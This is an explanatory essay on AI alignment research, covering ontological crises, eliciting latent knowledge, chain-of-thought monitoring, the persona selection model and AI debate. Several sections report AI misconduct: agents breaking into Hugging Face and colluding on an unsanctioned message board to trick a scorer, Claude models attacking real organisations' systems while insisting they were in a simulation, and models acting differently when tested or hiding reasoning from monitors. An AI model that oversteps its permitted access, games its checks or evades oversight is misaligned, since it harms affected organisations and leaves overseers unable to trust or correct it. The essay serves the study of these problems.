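Suppose engineers build a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine later replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its new model of the world may not include atoms, in which case it can no longer determine which outcomes satisfy its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology here is the set of things and states in its model of the world.

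People have such crises too. For most of history, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so lawmakers could write "the mother" without choosing between the two roles. Now one woman can carry a child conceived from another's egg, and old laws don't specify which of them is the mother. Countries have had to decide, and they have reached different answers.

De Blanc tried to automate the decision in a very simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. In its old model, the right-hand end was also the fourth place from the left, but in the new model these are different places.

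De Blanc's program looks for the translation that best lets each model stand in for the other. It translates a place in the new five-place model into the old four-place one, uses the old model to predict the effect of a step, and translates the result back. The closer this result is to the new model's prediction, the better the translation. The program also does this in the other direction and checks that matching places look the same to the agent. The best translation from ten runs matched the two left ends and the two right ends. It treated the middle of the five places as about equally likely to be the second or third of the old four. The agent should therefore go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

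De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computing for large ones. The example was also easy, because the two corridors were almost the same. If a machine divided up the world very differently from us, there might be several good translations of "keep the patients well" that agreed in every familiar case but disagreed in some new one.

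Engineers could avoid the crisis by giving the agent a goal that refers only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those inputs stay the same when its model of the world changes. AIXI works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent might manipulate it.

Language models have more information about what people want than the agent in the corridor does. Their training data includes arguments about surrogate mothers, and people give them instructions in words rather than as a formula over atoms. A good model can probably predict what its users would want in most unclear cases. But it might predict this correctly and still pursue something else, and asking it may not reveal this.

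### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and alarms. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses a series whose predicted pictures look good to people. But some actions would make the pictures look good without keeping the diamond safe, for example if a thief could take the diamond and hang a photograph of it in front of the camera. A system that predicts the picture correctly may well contain the information that the photograph is there. The problem is how to get the system to report that information.

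One approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault using the system's activations. People look at the camera picture, decide whether the diamond is there, and reward the reporter for giving the same answer. This training could produce a "direct translator", which reports the information the system has about the diamond, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person looking at the picture would believe and gives that as its answer.

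| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hangs up a photograph | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first two cases, the reporters give the same answers, so training doesn't favor either. In the third, the person is wrong, so training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly. The trainers can leave out any case they are unsure of, but then the two reporters give the same answers in every case that remains.

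The trainers could also stage a theft with a photograph, so that they know the right answer. This would expose a human simulator that is fooled by photographs, but the trainers can stage only the tricks they have thought of. Christiano and colleagues expect the problem to remain even if people have more time or help from other AI systems, because a reporter can learn to predict what these better-informed people would believe.

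All this could happen in a system that used only familiar concepts, but unfamiliar ones might make it worse. A direct translator only has to read a simple pattern if the system has one that means "the diamond is there", but it needs a long, complicated set of rules if the system keeps track of the vault in terms that nobody would recognise. A human simulator still needs only a good model of how people interpret pictures, so training may find it first.

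On the other hand, a solution might be very useful even if it didn't work for every concept. In the abstract of a talk, which Gerlach posted under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that getting at a model's knowledge would go much of the way towards making powerful AI safe, even if it worked only where it is fairly clear what the model knows and how to describe it to a person. Whether a diamond is in a vault is easy to state, and so are many of the facts that people most need from a machine.

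### Dangers without a name

Companies test models for dangers that people can name, such as deception, seeking power and resisting shutdown. Pierucci and colleagues argue that these names may describe a model's behaviour well without identifying its cause. Someone who says that a young sunflower is watching the sun will predict its movements correctly, but the plant turns because one side of its stem grows faster than the other. An AI agent that resists shutdown might likewise be responding to some combination of how closely people supervise it, which tools it has and how much of its task is left. In that case, a monitor that checked the network for something like a fear of death would find nothing.

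They would keep the existing tests and add their search for patterns that nobody can yet describe. A pattern that reliably appeared before acts of sabotage would be a useful warning, whatever it represented. But to find it, researchers need examples of sabotage they can recognise, so they might miss a kind of harm that nobody had thought to look for.

A familiar term may cover several different things. Pierucci and colleagues cite research on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. What a model writes about being tested, what researchers find in its activations and how it behaves don't always match. In one study, models that reasoned openly about being tested could become less likely to break rules covertly, and removing that reasoning could make them more likely to. A model may therefore look safe partly because it has recognised the test.

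Pierucci and colleagues also discuss several security tests that Anthropic investigated in 2026. The testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up let them reach real organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite a lot of evidence that it wasn't. Making it clearer that this wasn't a simulation didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic revised its account of the incident and warned against inferring what Claude believed from what it wrote.

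As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't evidence that Claude used a concept people lack. Another model in the investigation decided that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, and Anthropic described this as reasoning biased towards a conclusion that let the model continue. People reason similarly when they decide that the owner of a lost wallet won't miss the money.

### Reading a model's reasoning

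In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed" because its inner workings come from training rather than a plan. Engineers can find small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe how the whole thing works. Because training is so different from the process that produced human minds, he thinks nobody can assume that an AI system will follow human principles or apply them to new situations as a person would. He doesn't claim that machines have concepts beyond human understanding.

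Pachocki gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of the values they had learned. He sees no prospect of soon having a good theory to predict how a model will extend what it has learned, at least without help from more powerful AI. For now, he thinks ways of checking a model's alignment are arguably more important than the training methods meant to produce it.

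OpenAI relies mainly on reading the model's chain of thought. It rewards the model for results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so the model gains nothing by keeping a bad plan out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does.

It is partly luck that people can read models' reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from several rival companies, explains that today's usual network design forces models to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and that models have trouble leaving information out even when told to. The paper recommends more research on monitoring this reasoning but warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

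Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and controlling it.
- Models can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

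He hopes OpenAI can reverse some of this, for example by training monitors that also have access to the network's activations. He still expects doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

OpenAI's latest results fit his account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. The overview also says that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour. Flags count only misbehaviour that a monitor detected, so missed misbehaviour could explain some of the drop. OpenAI also reports improvements on other alignment tests. It concludes that it needs ways to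 check a model that don't depend on the model's chain of thought.

A change in network design could matter even more. An ordinary network passes activations through its layers once for each word it produces. Astra is a "looped Transformer", which passes them through some of the layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation between words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed because other companies might copy the design and take it further, though Astra itself was not necessarily harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

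If models stop writing out their reasoning, people will lose a valuable source of evidence. But the hidden reasoning may still use ordinary concepts, just as someone who does a sum in her head uses the same arithmetic as someone who does it on paper.

### A character with human traits

Learning from human writing may give a chatbot familiar motives as well as concepts. To predict the next line of a story, a network has to keep track of what each character wants and believes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that networks learn to simulate many characters in this way, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, people talking to a chatbot are dealing with something like a character in a story, and can use ordinary psychology to predict what it will do.

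The model explains some strange results. Researchers trained a network to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. A person who secretly sabotages other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, and the training seems to have made the Assistant more like such a person. The same training didn't have this effect when the request explicitly asked for insecure code, because a helpful person might write bad code when asked. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

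They think this should make it easier to check a model for bad motives, because dangerous behaviour would come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which the network would represent much as it represents them in people. One study provides some evidence for this. Inside a model that had become malicious, it found a pattern that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

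They acknowledge that this evidence may be lopsided. Patterns that a network learned from human writing may be easier to understand than those it develops in later training, so researchers may mostly be finding the first kind. They also don't know whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything a chatbot does. One extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, which holds that the underlying network has alien goals and only plays the part of the Assistant. The opposite view is that the network is more like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no goals.

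One of their experiments counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that stops just before the result of a coin toss. The user says he will ask for help with a probability problem if the coin lands heads, or with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. A neutral storyteller would make the two results about equally likely, but Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its later training, the network showed no such preference overall. So something seems to influence the text even when the Assistant isn't speaking, but its apparent preference for the harmless request is a familiar one.

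Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describe their account as a useful way of thinking that may become less accurate. AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal without human examples. If companies train language models for much longer on rewards, or on sensor readings and genetic data instead of conversation, the models may rely less on human characters.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

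The attack on Hugging Face let outside investigators see whether ordinary words could describe the motives of a large group of machines. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and some tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents began communicating on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack.

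METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that this was also the reason the agents most often gave for joining the attack. The agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the other agents, whom they tended to treat as peers. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Students who broke into an examiner's office to see the marking scheme would have much the same motives.

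The investigators had more trouble with the amount of material. They had about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Short extracts were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, and it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Agents running Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol misled the investigators.

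So the incident was almost impossible for a person to survey, but the agents' main motive was easy to state. The evidence for that motive comes partly from their chains of thought, which can mislead, as Claude's did about the simulation. Their behavior makes it more convincing, since they spent days trying to trick the scorer, as they would if the stated motive was real.

### Judging an argument between stronger minds

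A person may be able to supervise a system without following all its reasoning. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. The two defend different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. Irving and colleagues hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

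A board game shows how a debate could help a weak judge. Suppose each player always has 30 possible moves, and the question is whether White can force a win within ten moves, counting both sides. There are about 590 trillion ways to play those ten moves, far too many for a person to check. In a debate, the system that answers yes plays White and the one that answers no plays Black. If White can force a win, and the system playing White always finds the right move, it will win whatever Black does. The judge only has to know the rules and follow ten moves.

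Irving and colleagues generalised this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears from one system can settle problems in the class NP, for which every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. If two perfect debaters argue, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

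Real debaters aren't perfect. In 2020 Christiano and Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding its divisors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible divisors into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these smaller claims is false but can't tell which, and loses if it challenges a true one. It could show the judge the quick calculation instead, but a dispute about medicine or engineering may have no such shortcut.

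In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution. One system breaks its claim into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the mistake. The first system can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that step. If an argument has a thousand steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right. The judge can therefore doubt the argument even if nobody can find the mistake.

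They proved that an honest debater can win under this scheme with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The thousand-step argument doesn't meet this condition. If each step had a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about a 90% chance, and it could take a lot of checking to tell 99.9% from 99.99%. An argument with several independent lines of support would do better, but some true claims may not have such an argument.

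Debate can help with reasoning that is too long for a person to follow, because the judge looks at only a small part of it. But she has to understand the statement the debate ends on. If that statement depends on a concept that no human can acquire, she cannot judge it, however well the debaters argue.

### What incomprehensibility adds to the danger

A system can be easy to understand and still be dangerous. An expert can read every line of a short computer virus and know exactly how it will erase a hospital's files. Conversely, people trust guide dogs with their lives, although nobody can fully explain what happens in a dog's brain. According to OpenAI, Astra is better behaved than Sol even though it is harder to monitor.

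Poor understanding matters because it makes bad systems harder to detect. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 systems would misbehave if they thought nobody was watching, but pass every behavioural test. A system still has a 10% chance of being one of the bad ones, however many tests it passes.

Now suppose engineers can also examine the activations of 1,000 systems, 100 of them bad, using a method that catches 80% of the bad systems and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. They would approve 20 bad systems and 855 good ones, so an approved system would have about a 2% chance of being bad. If unfamiliar concepts made the activations harder to interpret, the method might catch only 20% of the bad systems. Engineers would then approve 80 of the same 100, four times as many, and the chance would be nearly 9%.

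The same difficulty affects repairs. Engineers can retrain a misbehaving system until the misbehavior stops, but the system may pass the next test whether it has lost its bad goal or learned to hide it.
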